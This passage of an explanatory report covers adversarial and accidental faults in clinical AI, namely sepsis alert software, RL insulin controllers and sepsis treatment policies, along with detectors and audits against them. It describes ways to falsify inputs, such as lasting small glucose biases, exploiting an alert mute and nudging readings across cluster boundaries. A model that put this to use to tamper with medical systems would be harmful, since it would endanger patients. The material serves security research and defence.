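The attack that flips outputs in both directions creates about 27 false alarms for every case it hides, because the system starts with 27 times as many correct low-risk outputs as correct high-risk ones. It also raises the number of alarms from 12,700 to 27,900, which a hospital would probably notice.

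An attack that only hides risk is much harder to spot. The number of alarms falls by less than 5%, and accuracy by about half a percentage point. Even if the attacker hid all 3,150 people the system had recognised, accuracy would still be 86%. Accuracy is also a poor guide when there is no attacker. Van Calster, Collins and colleagues (2024) point out in *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* that, at most clinically relevant thresholds, a model with wrong probabilities can have higher accuracy than one with the correct probabilities.

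Few attackers would want to reach everyone. If the attack in both directions reached one person in a hundred, it would add about 6 false negatives and 158 false positives. Most attackers would also want to push results in only one direction. For example, an applicant for life insurance would hide risk, while a clinic that earns more for sicker patients would exaggerate it.

### Why a missed case is harder to correct

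When an adaptive diagnostic system flags a patient as high risk, a clinician usually orders another test, which can clear the patient. If the system wrongly reports a low risk, it stops asking questions and nobody has a reason to order the test that would expose the mistake, so it may go unnoticed until the patient falls ill.

Suppose everyone with an alarm takes a second test that is right 90% of the time and relies on something the attacker cannot alter, such as a fresh blood sample. After the attack in both directions, this test clears about 22,800 of the 25,330 false positives. It finds none of the 1,930 false negatives, because none of those people takes it. It also wrongly clears about 260 of the 2,570 high-risk people who do take it. The hospital has to run 27,900 second tests instead of 12,700.

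A system that keeps reassessing its patients can catch a case it missed earlier. Some hospital software recalculates each patient's risk of sepsis every 15 minutes, so an attacker who wanted to hide a case would have to keep falsifying the data. If the system relies on a questionnaire that a person fills in once, a single false answer might be enough to hide the case.

### How the cost of each error sets the threshold

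A system that estimates risk needs a decision threshold, the risk above which someone acts. Let p be the patient's risk, C_FN the harm of missing a case, and C_FP the harm of acting on a false alarm. Doing nothing causes an average harm of p × C_FN, and acting causes (1 − p) × C_FP. Acting is therefore better whenever p is above

p_t = C_FP / (C_FP + C_FN).

*Extensions to decision curve analysis* (Vickers, Cronin and colleagues, 2008) gives the example of a man who would have a prostate biopsy if his risk of cancer were 20% or more, but not if it were lower. His choice implies that he considers a missed cancer four times as bad as an unnecessary biopsy, since 1/(1 + 4) = 0.2.

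People weigh these harms differently. Researchers in Van Calster and colleagues' field asked clinicians from several countries how high the risk of cancer should be before a woman with an ovarian tumour has more extensive surgery, and the answers ranged from 5% to 40%. A surgeon who uses a 5% threshold accepts up to 19 unnecessary operations for each necessary one, while a surgeon who uses 40% accepts up to 1.5.

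The questionnaire's threshold, a real risk of about 4.5%, is a by-product of its training sample, not the result of such a discussion. Using it implies that a missed case is 21 times as bad as a false alarm. That ratio might be suitable if an alarm leads to a phone call from a nurse, but hardly if it leads to surgery.

Vickers and colleagues combine the two errors in a single figure, the net benefit:

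net benefit = TP/n − (FP/n) × p_t/(1 − p_t),

where TP and FP are the numbers of true and false positives among n people. At a threshold of 10%, a missed case counts nine times as much as a false alarm. The unattacked system in the table then has a net benefit of 0.021, equivalent to finding 2,090 high-risk people in 100,000 without any false alarms. The attack that only hides risk lowers this to 0.015. The attack in both directions lowers it to −0.002, so patients would be slightly better off if everyone ignored the system.

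The questionnaire's ratio treats a missed case as 21 times as bad as a false alarm. At that ratio, and with the same sensitivity and specificity, the attack in both directions roughly halves the net benefit, from 0.027 to 0.014, but the system is still worth using. The extra false alarms do more total harm than the extra missed cases unless a missed case is more than 27 times as bad as a false alarm. An attacker who wants to make a screening system useless may therefore do better by causing false alarms than by hiding cases.

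### Sepsis alerts without an attacker

Evidence on the effects of such errors in practice comes from software that made them without being attacked. The best-studied example is the Epic Sepsis Model. Epic Systems, a large American supplier of electronic health records, built it to warn staff about sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection that damages the organs. The first of its two versions is a regression model, and the second combines many decision trees. Neither uses RL. The model's record is evidence of what happens after a wrong output, but not of how often an attack would produce one.

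Epic released the first version of its sepsis model in 2018, and hundreds of US hospitals adopted it. A 2021 evaluation at the University of Michigan found that it missed two-thirds of sepsis cases. Its AUC there was 0.63, while Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* (Patel, Crusco and colleagues, 2026) combined this result with those of two later studies and got an AUC of 0.65. The model also used antibiotic orders as an input, so some of its warnings reflected what doctors already suspected. When another team counted only the scores from before treatment began, the AUC fell to 0.47, slightly worse than guessing.

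A second version followed in 2022, which hospitals can retrain on their own records. By August 2025, 731 hospitals were using it, while more than 100 healthcare organisations still used the first version. Three evaluations appeared in 2026:

- Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, studied 227,091 hospital visits in four health systems. For each system, they picked the alert threshold that caught 60% of cases.
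- Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026), in *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, studied 31,951 hospital stays in the Boston area. They used Epic's suggested threshold and a version without local retraining.
- Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, studied 198,494 visits at Mass General Brigham, another health system based in Boston. They used a threshold that balanced the two kinds of error.

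| Evaluation | Version | Sensitivity | Specificity | Share of alarms that were right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michigan, 2021 | 1 | 33% | 83% | 12% |
| Wong and colleagues | 2 | 60% | 83–96% | 13–26% |
| Tuttle and colleagues | 2 | 62% | 88% | 14.5% |
| Dutta and colleagues | 2 | 82% | 81% | 11% |

The second version was clearly better, but 74% to 89% of its alarms were still wrong. The share of correct alarms varied twofold among Wong and colleagues' four health systems, even without an attacker. A hospital that saw this share fall could not easily tell whether someone was tampering with the data or the mix of patients had changed.

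These sensitivities probably understate the number of missed cases. The model gives no reliable score in a patient's first hour without a blood count, so Wong and colleagues left out patients who developed sepsis before they had a reliable score. At Michigan, these patients made up 30% of all sepsis cases, and counting them as missed lowers the sensitivity there from 60% to 42%. The researchers also counted a patient as having sepsis only if a clinician had ordered cultures and antibiotics, so the missed cases exclude patients whose sepsis nobody recognised or treated.

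### What delay costs

A missed sepsis case harms the patient mainly by delaying antibiotics. Dutta and colleagues cite research in which each hour of delay raised mortality by 4%, while *Evaluation of sepsis CDS tool knowledge and utilization among graduate medical trainees* (2026) cites a figure of about 8%.

Simple comparisons can exaggerate the effect of delayed antibiotics, because patients treated late also differ in other ways. *Optimal timing of antibiotics administration for sepsis or septic shock* (2026) covers 15,317 emergency patients. Of those who received antibiotics within an hour, 35.9% died in hospital, compared with 47.4% of those who waited longer. After the researchers adjusted for severity of illness and other differences, prompt treatment lowered the rate of death by only about 6%. The risk of death rose more noticeably after a delay of about three hours.

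The harm from delaying antibiotics also depends on how likely sepsis is. In *Mortality and antibiotic timing in deep learning-derived surviving sepsis campaign risk groups* (2025), timing made no difference to patients with only possible sepsis. Patients with probable sepsis did best when they received antibiotics within an hour. In the group most likely to go into shock, waiting longer than an hour raised the odds of death by 42% at the main study site, but there was no clear effect at a smaller second site.

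The patients whom the software misses on its own probably tend to have mild or confusing readings. An attacker could make the software miss a patient whose true readings are alarming, for whom a delay is more dangerous. But a nurse or doctor at the bedside is more likely to notice such a patient without an alert, so the delay may be shorter.

Trials of sepsis alerts suggest roughly how much longer a patient waits for antibiotics when an alert fails to appear. *Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision Support in Internal Medicine* (2026), a systematic review, describes two randomised studies. In one, with 598 emergency patients, an alert combined with an automatic message to a pharmacist cut the median time to antibiotics from 3.0 hours to 2.3. In the other, at a Thai hospital, the median fell from 50 minutes to 46, and the share of patients treated within an hour rose from 60% to 68%.

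Suppressing the alert would remove this head start but leave the patient with ordinary care. A typical patient would lose between a few minutes and about 40 minutes, although some would lose much more. This estimate assumes that staff watch their patients as closely as they would without the software, which may not hold once they rely on it.

Outside sepsis, researchers have mostly studied mistakes by clinicians. In *Incidence, contributing factors, and predictors of diagnostic errors in medical inpatients* (2026), reviewers found diagnostic errors in 52 of 347 patients. The errors harmed 43 of the 52, five of them seriously. The errors most often involved a missed or late diagnosis of an infection or of heart or vascular disease. *Framing diagnostic error* (2024) cites an estimate that 5.7% of US emergency visits involve a diagnostic error and that 0.3% of patients suffer serious preventable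 harm as a result.

Together, these figures suggest that between 5% and 10% of diagnostic errors cause serious harm. That rate does not apply to the 580 extra false negatives in the worked example. Those people have a raised risk of dying within four years, and for many of them there may be no treatment that an earlier warning would have let them start sooner.

### What false alarms cost

According to Patel and colleagues, the usual results of false alarms are unnecessary tests and antibiotics, avoidable transfers to intensive care, and alert fatigue, in which staff see so many false alarms that they stop paying attention. Unnecessary antibiotics can damage the kidneys, lower the platelet count, and cause allergic reactions or infection with the gut bacterium *Clostridioides difficile*, according to *Responsible use of new antibiotics for critically ill patients* (2026). They also encourage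 resistant bacteria, which can harm people who never had an alarm.

It is unclear how much of this harm sepsis alerts cause. Dutta et al. and Tuttle et al. ran the model without showing its alarms to clinicians, so the alarms did not affect treatment. Wong et al. studied alerts in live use but did not measure their effect on patients' health.

The harm from a false alarm depends heavily on what staff do next. At Dutta and colleagues' threshold, the model flagged 21% of all visits, and staff would have had to assess about nine patients to find one with sepsis. The model's net benefit was positive only at low thresholds, where the calculation gives false alarms little weight. The model may be worth having if an alarm leads to a quick check by a nurse, but not if it leads straight to antibiotics. Wong and colleagues recommend such bedside checks, or a short team discussion, to sort true alarms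 from false ones. The same checks would catch many false alarms caused by an attacker, as long as the nurse examined the patient rather than just rereading the falsified record.

But staff time is limited. Wong and colleagues calculated that a hospital would have to handle 21 to 35 alerts to catch one case of sepsis in the following 12 hours. Tuttle and colleagues counted 24 false alerts for every true one and doubted that a hospital could sustain this. Many of the trainee doctors in the 2026 survey of sepsis alerts found them disruptive and unhelpful.

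Many hospitals mute the software for a time after each alert, so a false positive can cause a later false negative. When Tuttle and colleagues simulated an eight-hour mute, the AUC for individual predictions fell from 0.62 to 0.53, close to the 0.5 expected from random guessing. Their explanation is that patients who later develop sepsis often set off a false alarm early in their stay, and the mute then blocks the alert they need.

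An attacker could exploit the same rule. A single false reading soon after admission could trigger an alarm. A doctor would examine the patient and find nothing wrong, and the software would raise no more alarms for eight hours. If sepsis began during that time, the attacker would not need to falsify any more data to hide it. None of the three evaluations tested this kind of attack.

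## An insulin controller fed false glucose readings

An automated insulin system doses the patient directly, unlike a sepsis alert, which has no effect until a nurse or doctor acts on it. A false glucose reading can therefore cause harm before anyone has looked at it. People with type 1 diabetes, who produce little or no insulin, wear these insulin systems all day. A sensor under the skin sends a glucose reading about every five minutes to a control program, which calculates a dose for a pump to deliver. Each dose affects later readings, and the loop repeats about 288 times a day.

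Too much insulin causes hypoglycaemia (glucose below 70 mg/dL), which in severe cases can kill within hours. Too little lets glucose rise, which usually does harm more slowly. Venugopalan, Vijayanand and colleagues (2024), in *GlucOS*, note that injected insulin can take up to six hours to act fully and that nothing can remove it from the body, so a controller that has overdosed a patient can only stop giving more.

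### How RL4BG learned to dose

Fox, Lee and colleagues (2020), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Closed-Loop Blood Glucose Control*, built RL4BG, a learned insulin controller. It uses the last four hours of data (48 glucose readings and 48 insulin doses) to choose the dose for the next five minutes, up to roughly the amount the patient would take for a normal meal. Users of most current systems have to announce their meals, but RL4BG must infer from the readings alone that someone has eaten.

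Fox and colleagues trained the insulin controller in a simulator that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) accepts as a substitute for animal trials. The simulator has 30 virtual patients, ten each of children, adolescents and adults. Each patient got a separate policy, trained on about 16 years of simulated data. The reward is the negative of a risk score that rises faster for low glucose than for high. A glucose value of 70 mg/dL scores as badly as 280, and the best value under the published formula is about 140. The simulated sensor had ordinary noise but no tampering.

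The comparison was a proportional-integral-derivative (PID) controller, the most common basis of commercial systems at the time. RL4BG and the PID controller both kept glucose between 70 and 180 mg/dL for about 72% of the time. RL4BG allowed less low glucose, with a median of 0.7% of the time below 70 mg/dL, compared with 2.0% for PID.

Those results depended on carefully selecting which version of each policy to use. When Fox and colleagues used the last version from training, glucose fell below 5 mg/dL in 45% of the ten-day test runs. They then kept only versions that had stayed above 30 mg/dL in a separate check and chose the one with the lowest risk, which cut the failure rate to 0.07%. Unlike real people, the virtual patients never ate in response to low glucose, so the failures overstate the danger. The failures were also easy to miss, as one variant of the controller went more than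 12 years of simulated testing without one, then failed 20 times in the full set of 9,000 runs.

### Two kinds of sensor fault

In *Security Analysis of RL-Based Artificial Pancreas Systems*, Chang, Krish and Rahmati (2024) tested RL4BG with two classes of sensor fault, either of which could arise naturally or from an attack. The first, denial of service, simulates a worst-case sensor failure. The second is subtle manipulation that lasts longer and is harder to notice.

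They concluded that controllers of this kind may be vulnerable to abnormal readings. In an updated version, *On the Security of RL–Based Artificial Pancreas Systems*, Chang, Krish and Rahmati (2026) dropped the "may". Both versions call for adversarial training. Their abstracts give no fault sizes, patient groups or times in range, and name no conventional controller for comparison. The abstracts therefore support the claim that false readings can make RL4BG unsafe, but they don't show how unsafe, or whether a simpler controller would have performed better.

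*KnowSafe* (2023), another simulation study, illustrates some of the faults researchers consider realistic. It covers 17,640 runs on 20 virtual patients, and its faults included freezing the glucose reading at its last value and adding 32 or 64 mg/dL to it.

Sensors also go wrong without an attacker. Niu and Lam (2025), in *Securing Automated Insulin Delivery Systems*, list signal dropouts, poor calibration and pressure from lying on the sensor during sleep. This pressure produces a falsely low reading. *Flexible Blood Glucose Control* (2025) reports that controllers often respond as if glucose had really dropped and cut the insulin. Niu and Lam also report that researchers have demonstrated attacks that inject false readings, that the FDA warned of security weaknesses in these systems in 2019, and that manufacturers have recalled several products over security concerns.

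### Why a small lasting error can do more harm than a large brief one

Suppose a controller aims for 110 mg/dL and the sensor reads 50 mg/dL too high. When the true value is 110, the sensor reads 160, so the controller gives more insulin. It continues until the reading reaches the 110 target. The true value is then 60, and the patient has hypoglycaemia.

A PID controller calculates the insulin dose as a weighted sum of three terms: the current gap between the reading and the target, the total of all past gaps, and the latest change in the reading. The second term grows for as long as the reading stays above the target, so by design the controller cannot settle until the reading reaches the target.

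A simplified calculation shows why the duration of an error matters. Assume that true glucose starts at the target of 110 mg/dL, and that each dose closes a tenth of the gap between the displayed value and the target by the next reading. A single reading that is 200 too high lowers true glucose by 20, to 90. The next readings are correct, so the controller holds back insulin and glucose recovers. If every reading is 50 too high, true glucose falls by only 5 at the first step, but the controller keeps correcting a gap that does not exist. After 16 readings, or 80 minutes, true glucose is below 70 and still falling towards 60. The smaller error is also harder to spot, since a jump of 200 mg/dL in five minutes is obviously wrong.

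This calculation leaves out the slow action of insulin. A controller may give several more doses before the first has taken full effect, and glucose could then drop below 60 before it settles. A brief error can also be dangerous if the controller can give a large dose at once. RL4BG can give a whole meal's worth of insulin in five minutes, so a short false rise that looked like a meal might be enough to trigger a dangerous dose.

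RL4BG has no fixed target, but its risk score is lowest near 140 mg/dL. If RL4BG kept the displayed glucose there while the sensor read 50 too high, the true value would be near 90, which is safe. An ordinary dip of more than 20 would then cause hypoglycaemia while the display still showed nearly 120. The display would give the user no reason to do a finger-prick test, though a user who felt shaky might do one anyway.

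Feedback corrects for other kinds of error much better. *Advanced Hybrid Automated Insulin Delivery System* (2025) describes a conventional controller that predicts glucose with a model of the patient. With correct settings, it kept simulated patients' glucose in range 92% of the time on average. This fell only to 87.7% when the settings persistently understated the patient's background insulin needs, and to 87.0% when they understated the carbohydrate in meals. The controller could compensate because accurate readings showed that glucose was too high, but it has no such check on the readings themselves.

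### Altered readings in a glucose-forecasting app

Some diabetes apps forecast a patient's glucose and use the forecast to suggest an insulin dose. In *Systematically Assessing the Security Risks of AI/ML-enabled Connected Healthcare Systems* (2024), Elnawawy, Hallajiyan and colleagues argued from known weaknesses in connected devices that an attacker could alter readings on their way to such an app. They then measured how altered readings would change the forecast. The maker of the commercial app they had in mind keeps its method confidential, so they used a published neural network instead, with stored records from six people with type 1 diabetes. The network only forecasts glucose and is not an RL policy.

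The attacker could change the sensor readings but not the records of meals or insulin, and did not know the model's structure. The attacker tried to make the model forecast high glucose when the true value was normal or low, which could lead the app to recommend insulin to someone who needed none. During fasting, the attack made the forecast high in 67% to 100% of normal cases, depending on the patient. After a meal, when the threshold for high glucose is 180 mg/dL instead of 125, it succeeded in 44% to 98% of normal cases and 28% to 100% of low ones.

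These rates are less alarming than they look because the attack replaced readings with values that were themselves above the threshold, up to 499 mg/dL, and a good forecasting model should predict high glucose when recent readings are high. The experiment therefore mostly measured how closely the model follows its input. The low rates suggest that, for some patients, the rest of the record partly outweighed the false readings. Elnawawy and colleagues suspect that a richer history made some patients' models harder to mislead. They knew of no real attack on such a system.

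### Detecting a false reading

A separate program might detect false readings that the controller cannot. In *Detection of Bias Injection Attacks on the Glucose Sensor*, Tosun, Teixeira and colleagues (2022) compare each reading with the value predicted by a mathematical model of the patient. They square the difference, divide it by its normal variance, and raise an alarm if the result exceeds a threshold. A typical threshold gives a false alarm on 5% of normal readings, or about 14 times a day at 288 readings a day. A higher threshold would reduce false alarms but miss more attacks.

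Meals are the main difficulty, because food also makes glucose climb faster than predicted and people often misjudge how much carbohydrate they have eaten. Tosun and colleagues' program estimates the true size of a meal from at least seven readings, or about 35 minutes of data, and raises the alarm threshold meanwhile. This makes a bias added during a meal somewhat harder to detect. The method worked against a constant bias in numerical simulations, but that is a simple attack. Tosun and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker with full knowledge of the model could alter readings without making an alarm more likely.

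Other detectors learn from data what normal readings look like. Elnawawy, Mitra and colleagues (2026) suspected in *ROAST* that training such detectors on every available patient makes them too tolerant. One person in their data regularly had glucose above 130 mg/dL without any attack, so a falsely raised reading looked normal for that person, and a detector trained on everyone missed many of the attacks. ROAST simulates attacks on each patient's data, then trains the detector only on patients for whom the attacks had little effect, using both their normal and attacked readings.

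The tests used records from 12 people with diabetes and two large intensive-care datasets, one for predicting death and the other for predicting sepsis. The attacker changed a single vital sign in each. Compared with training on normal data from all patients, ROAST raised recall, the share of attacks detected, by a relative average of 16.2% in black-box attacks and 3.9% in white-box attacks. Gains ranged from 90% for one detector on the mortality data to almost nothing for others. Training also took 88% less time, not counting the initial simulation of attacks.

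Among the patients who were easier to attack, average recall rose from 0.65 to 0.71, so the detectors still missed almost three in ten attacks. Against PGD, ROAST had a recall of 0.62, slightly lower than the 0.65 from training on normal and attacked data from all patients. Precision, the share of alarms that are correct, mostly held steady, but for one type of detector it fell from 0.60 to 0.39 under FGSM.

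The comparison may also overstate ROAST's advantage. For four of their five detectors, Elnawawy and colleagues set the threshold as if half the training data were attacks. That suits ROAST's mixed data, but a detector trained only on normal readings would treat about half of them as suspicious. The researchers kept the setting the same to isolate the effect of the training data, so the baseline for these four is not a well-tuned ordinary detector. The simulated attackers also did not know that a detector was present, and an attacker who knew could look for changes that fool both programs.

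### New patients and a safeguard during use

A controller can also fail through distribution shift, when it treats a patient unlike those it trained on. *Safety Generalization Under Distribution Shift in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Kwon, Lamp and Feng, 2026) measured this with eight safe RL algorithms, which penalise dangerous states during training. The simulator covers type 1 diabetes and type 2 diabetes with and without a pump. The policies recommend meals and extra insulin doses, while the background dose stays fixed. Each policy trained on one virtual patient and then treated nine others of the same age group and diabetes type.

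Seven of the eight algorithms kept the training patient's glucose in range 83% to 89% of the time. With new patients, this fell to 74% to 78%. The eighth algorithm kept glucose in range less than 40% of the time in both cases. Training on a single patient is a severe test, and a policy trained on many patients might lose less, but the results show that meeting a safety limit in training does not guarantee meeting it with a new patient.

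Kwon and colleagues then added a shield, a program that checks the policy's recommendations during use. It forecasts glucose for the actions the policy favours and makes an action less likely if the forecast falls below 80 mg/dL or rises too high. If the current reading is below 60, it blocks insulin and recommends carbohydrate. The table shows the change in time in range, in percentage points. Averages are over all eight algorithms.

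| Virtual patients | Average change | Smallest and largest | Algorithms with more variable glucose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Type 1, pump | +4.5 | −0.2 to +8.1 | 0 of 8 |
| Type 2, pump | +7.8 | +2.0 to +14.2 | 2 of 8 |
| Type 2, no pump | +4.4 | +0.7 to +11.8 | 3 of 8 |

The shield helped most algorithms, but it could not compensate for a bad policy because it mainly chooses among actions the policy already favours. A simpler shield with fixed rules often made glucose control worse. It overcorrected high glucose, which caused low glucose, and then recommended food, which made glucose high again.

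The experiment did not include false readings, and the shield's design offers little protection against them. The shield starts its forecast from the latest sensor value, so a reading that is 50 mg/dL too high makes the whole forecast about 50 mg/dL too high. The safety margin is only 10 mg/dL, the difference between the shield's limit of 80 and the clinical limit of 70. With the same sensor error, the emergency rule would not act until the true value had fallen below 10 mg/dL.

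The safeguard in GlucOS, a system built by Venugopalan and colleagues, has the same weakness. GlucOS, which seven people have used, lets a neural network choose the dose but compares it with the dose from a simple PID controller. The network can deliver at most three hours' worth of background insulin more than the PID controller would. This limits the damage from a faulty or malicious network. But both controllers rely on the same sensor, which Venugopalan and colleagues assume nobody has tampered with. A falsely high reading would raise both doses, and the difference might stay within the limit.

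### Would a conventional controller do any better?

None of these studies shows that a learned controller is more fragile than a conventional one when both receive the same false readings. Tosun and colleagues observe that closed-loop controllers rely on accurate sensor data, and the example of the sensor that reads 50 too high involves no learning. A lasting bias would cause dosing errors in both RL4BG and a PID controller because both rely on the sensor.

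There are still reasons to suspect that the two controllers differ in robustness. RL4BG delivered most of its insulin for a meal within an hour, while the PID controller took more than 90 minutes, so a false rise in glucose might draw a dangerous dose from RL4BG sooner. The worst attack on a PID controller is also fairly easy to work out, because higher readings generally mean more insulin, whereas a neural network that takes in 48 readings may respond strongly to an odd pattern that nobody would think to test. However, RL4BG kept its patients out of hypoglycaemia more of the time, which leaves more room for error.

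Fox and colleagues published their code, so other researchers could run both controllers on the same 30 patients, with the same meals and false readings. Because the two controllers start from different levels of hypoglycaemia, a useful comparison would measure how much each fault adds.

The question is not yet urgent for people who wear a pump. Venugopalan and colleagues found in 2024 that no automated insulin system used deep neural networks, so none used a controller like RL4BG. A poster by Venugopalan, Vijayanand and King (2024), also titled *GlucOS*, names Omnipod 5, Control-IQ and iLet among the commercial systems that do not support machine learning. But a survey of FDA-approved devices by Elnawawy, Hallajiyan and colleagues lists d-Nav, a program that only recommends insulin doses, as using neural networks, though not RL.

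Newer learned controllers are still used only in simulators. In *DiabAgent* (2026), for example, a language model manages the glucose of virtual patients. It controlled glucose less well in a simulated adolescent girl whose sensor drifted while her pump leaked insulin, but because both faults were present, this case does not isolate the effect of the sensor drift.

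## Sepsis and radiotherapy policies tested with altered inputs

Researchers can run an insulin controller on virtual patients, but they mostly train and evaluate sepsis policies on stored records of real patients. They can alter a blood result in such a record and see how the recommended dose changes, but not how the patient would have responded to the new dose. The sepsis tests below therefore measure only changes in recommendations. A radiotherapy planning study also recalculated a treatment plan after an attack.

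### The AI Clinician

Doctors treat the low blood pressure of severe sepsis with intravenous fluid and, if that is not enough, with vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure. The traditional target is a mean arterial pressure above 65 mmHg. According to *Artificial intelligence in health care*, a single target now looks unsuitable, and doctors still debate the balance between fluid and vasopressors. More than 40% of patients with septic shock, the most severe form of sepsis, die in hospital.

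Komorowski, Celi and colleagues (2018), in *The Artificial Intelligence Clinician learns optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, built the AI Clinician to learn this balance from past treatment. They divided each patient's record into four-hour steps and described each step with nearly 50 values, such as vital signs, blood results and fluid balance. A clustering algorithm sorted these descriptions into 750 groups, which became the states of an MDP. Each of the 25 actions combines one of five levels of fluid with one of five levels of vasopressor. The reward is +100 if the patient is alive after 90 days and −100 if not. The researchers estimated from the records how patients in each state fared after each action, then calculated the policy with the highest expected reward.

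Because of this grouping, the policy responds to altered inputs in jumps. It assigns a patient to the state with the nearest centre, so a change within the same group has no effect, while a tiny change across a boundary can lead to a different dose. The smallest change that takes a patient x from the group with centre a to the boundary with the group around b has length

(‖x − b‖² − ‖x − a‖²) / (2‖a − b‖).

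Suppose lactate were the only input and two neighbouring groups had centres at 1.8 and 3.0 mmol/L. For a reading of 2.3, the formula gives (0.49 − 0.25)/2.4 = 0.1, so a reading just above 2.4 would put the patient in the other group. FGSM cannot be used here because there is no gradient, but an attacker with the published code could rebuild the groups and calculate the nearest boundary exactly.

Komorowski and colleagues estimated that their policy was worth more than the doctors' decisions. They used importance sampling, which weights each past patient by how closely the actual treatment agrees with the policy. In a separate set of hospitals, mortality was lowest where the doctors' doses matched the policy's. Critics led by Jeter applied the same kind of importance-sampling estimate to a policy of never giving any drug, and that policy usually scored higher than the doctors.

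In their reply, *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Clinician and optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* (2019), Komorowski, Celi and colleagues pointed out that the estimate for the no-drug policy uses only patients who received no drugs, and these are the healthiest patients. They argued that the AI Clinician does not benefit in this way, because it recommends vasopressors more often than doctors do. This is a fair defence of the policy, but a method that can rank giving no drugs above ordinary care provides weak evidence for any policy. They also described the system as a proof of concept, "nowhere near ready" to recommend doses directly.

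Ji, Oberst and colleagues (2020), in *Trajectory Inspection*, rebuilt the AI Clinician and looked for recommendations that doctors had rarely followed. In one state, where most measurements were nearly normal, doctors most often gave 30 ml of fluid and no vasopressor, but the policy recommended 848 ml and a moderate vasopressor dose. Only six training patients in this state had received that treatment, and all survived. Of the 161 who had received the usual treatment, 148 (92%) survived. If one of the six had died, the raw survival rate for the rare treatment would have been 83%, lower than for the usual treatment.

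Ji and colleagues examined the 100 states in which doctors had least often chosen the policy's action. Doctors usually gave no vasopressors in 99 of these states, but the policy recommended them in 87, often at a high dose. The 100 states accounted for about a quarter of the training data.

### How design choices change the policy

In *Is Deep Reinforcement Learning Ready for Practical Applications in Healthcare?*, Lu, Shahn and colleagues (2020) varied, one at a time, the choices in building a sepsis policy that have nothing to do with any particular patient. They trained deep Q-networks, neural networks that estimate Q-values, on the records of 7,956 patients from MIMIC-III. This public database of intensive-care stays at a Boston hospital was also used for the AI Clinician. The researchers compared how often each policy recommended each of the 25 dose combinations.

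Leaving past treatment out of the observation raised the recommended vasopressor doses by a factor of 1.6 to 1.8 and fluid doses by a factor of 1.7 to 3.1. Lu and colleagues suggest, plausibly, that a policy without that history cannot account for the fact that another dose is more dangerous for a patient who has already had a lot. Excess fluid can build up in the lungs, and vasopressors can damage the heart.

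Other changes were harder to justify medically. Lengthening the time step from one hour to four made the policy recommend vasopressors 40% more often. With a different but equally reasonable network for summarising the patient's history, longer steps mainly made the policy recommend more fluid. Even changing the random seed, which sets the network's starting values, changed how often the policy recommended vasopressors. The estimated value of the policies hardly differed between seeds, so the data gave no reason to prefer one policy over another.

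In *Exploring Time-Step Size in Reinforcement Learning for Sepsis Treatment*, Sun and Tang (2025) later compared time steps of one, two, four and eight hours on 18,377 stays. Steps of one or two hours gave the best overall results. But in their more stable set-up, all the estimated values lay between 91 and 98 on a scale of 0 to 100, and the doctors scored 94. The test set held about 2,760 stays, but when Sun and Tang evaluated these policies on hourly data, the estimates were only as informative as data from 26 to 50 patients. Most patients' treatment differed too much from the policy's recommendations to add much to the estimates.

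These results make tests with altered inputs harder to interpret. If a false lactate result changes a dose by 10%, the change may be smaller than the difference between two copies of the policy trained with different random seeds. A test therefore needs several such copies. It also needs a standard of good treatment other than the policy's original dose, which may be arbitrary.

### Three tests with altered records

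Ren and Liao (2026), in *Unmasking Toxic Mimicry in Medical Offline Reinforcement Learning for ICU Sepsis Management*, altered one or more measurements in stored MIMIC-III records and checked whether the recommended dose moved in the direction treatment guidelines imply. They call these tests counterfactual clinical audits.

Ren and Liao audited two models that recommend doses of fluid and vasopressor from the last 24 hours of a patient's record, divided into four-hour steps with 44 measurements each. The first, the Medical Decision Transformer (MedDT), also receives the doses that doctors gave earlier and a figure for the future reward. Although researchers usually class this design as RL, Ren and Liao trained it purely by imitation, to predict what the doctors did next.

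Ren and Liao developed the second model, HCT-RL, themselves. It does not receive earlier doses as a separate input. It learns Q-values from rewards, with a penalty for overrating treatments absent from the records, and learns partly by imitation.

In the first test, Ren and Liao added random noise, typically half a standard deviation in size, to creatinine, a blood measure of kidney function. They measured how much the recommended doses changed on average and treated smaller changes as better. In the second test, they set every lactate value in the 24 hours to the same number, using 15 levels from two standard deviations below average to five above. Treatment should increase as lactate rises.

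The third test lowered blood pressure in ten steps, first alone and then while raising heart rate and lactate. The three changes together suggest shock, so the vasopressor dose should rise faster in the second case. Ren and Liao then repeated the first and third tests on MIMIC-IV, a newer database from the same hospital, without retraining the models.

| Measure | MedDT | HCT-RL |
|---|---|---|
| Error in predicting doctors' doses | 0.0098 | 0.0742 |
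| Estimated value of the policy | 65.3 | 63.4 |
| Dose change after creatinine noise, MIMIC-III | 0.060 | 0.032 |
| Dose change after creatinine noise, MIMIC-IV | 0.062 | 0.003 |
| Rank correlation of treatment with lactate | −0.67 | +1.00 |
| Extra vasopressor response to combined signs of shock, MIMIC-III | about 0 | positive |
| Extra vasopressor response to combined signs of shock, MIMIC-IV | negative | positive |

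MedDT did better on the two conventional measures but worse on every audit. As lactate rose, its recommended treatment fell to about 15% below the starting level, then partly recovered at the most extreme values. HCT-RL's recommended treatment rose steadily by about 10%. On MIMIC-IV, MedDT recommended less vasopressor for low blood pressure with other signs of shock than for low blood pressure alone. A doctor who followed this advice would undertreat the sicker patient. *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* (Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues, 2026) examines how often doctors would follow such advice.

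The creatinine result is the least worrying. The table's figures are averages over five training runs, and they show a smaller gap between MedDT and HCT-RL on MIMIC-III than the 2.8-fold difference Ren and Liao highlight from a single run. In these averages, the gap widened on MIMIC-IV because HCT-RL's response almost vanished, while MedDT's hardly changed. Ren and Liao instead attribute the wider gap to MedDT becoming more sensitive. They do not explain why HCT-RL responded only a tenth as much to the same noise in the newer records.

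It is also debatable whether a sepsis policy should ignore creatinine. A rising value can mean the kidneys are failing, which matters when a doctor decides how much fluid to give. The noise was random, and an attacker who chose all six creatinine values could move the dose about √6, or 2.4, times as far if the model were roughly linear.

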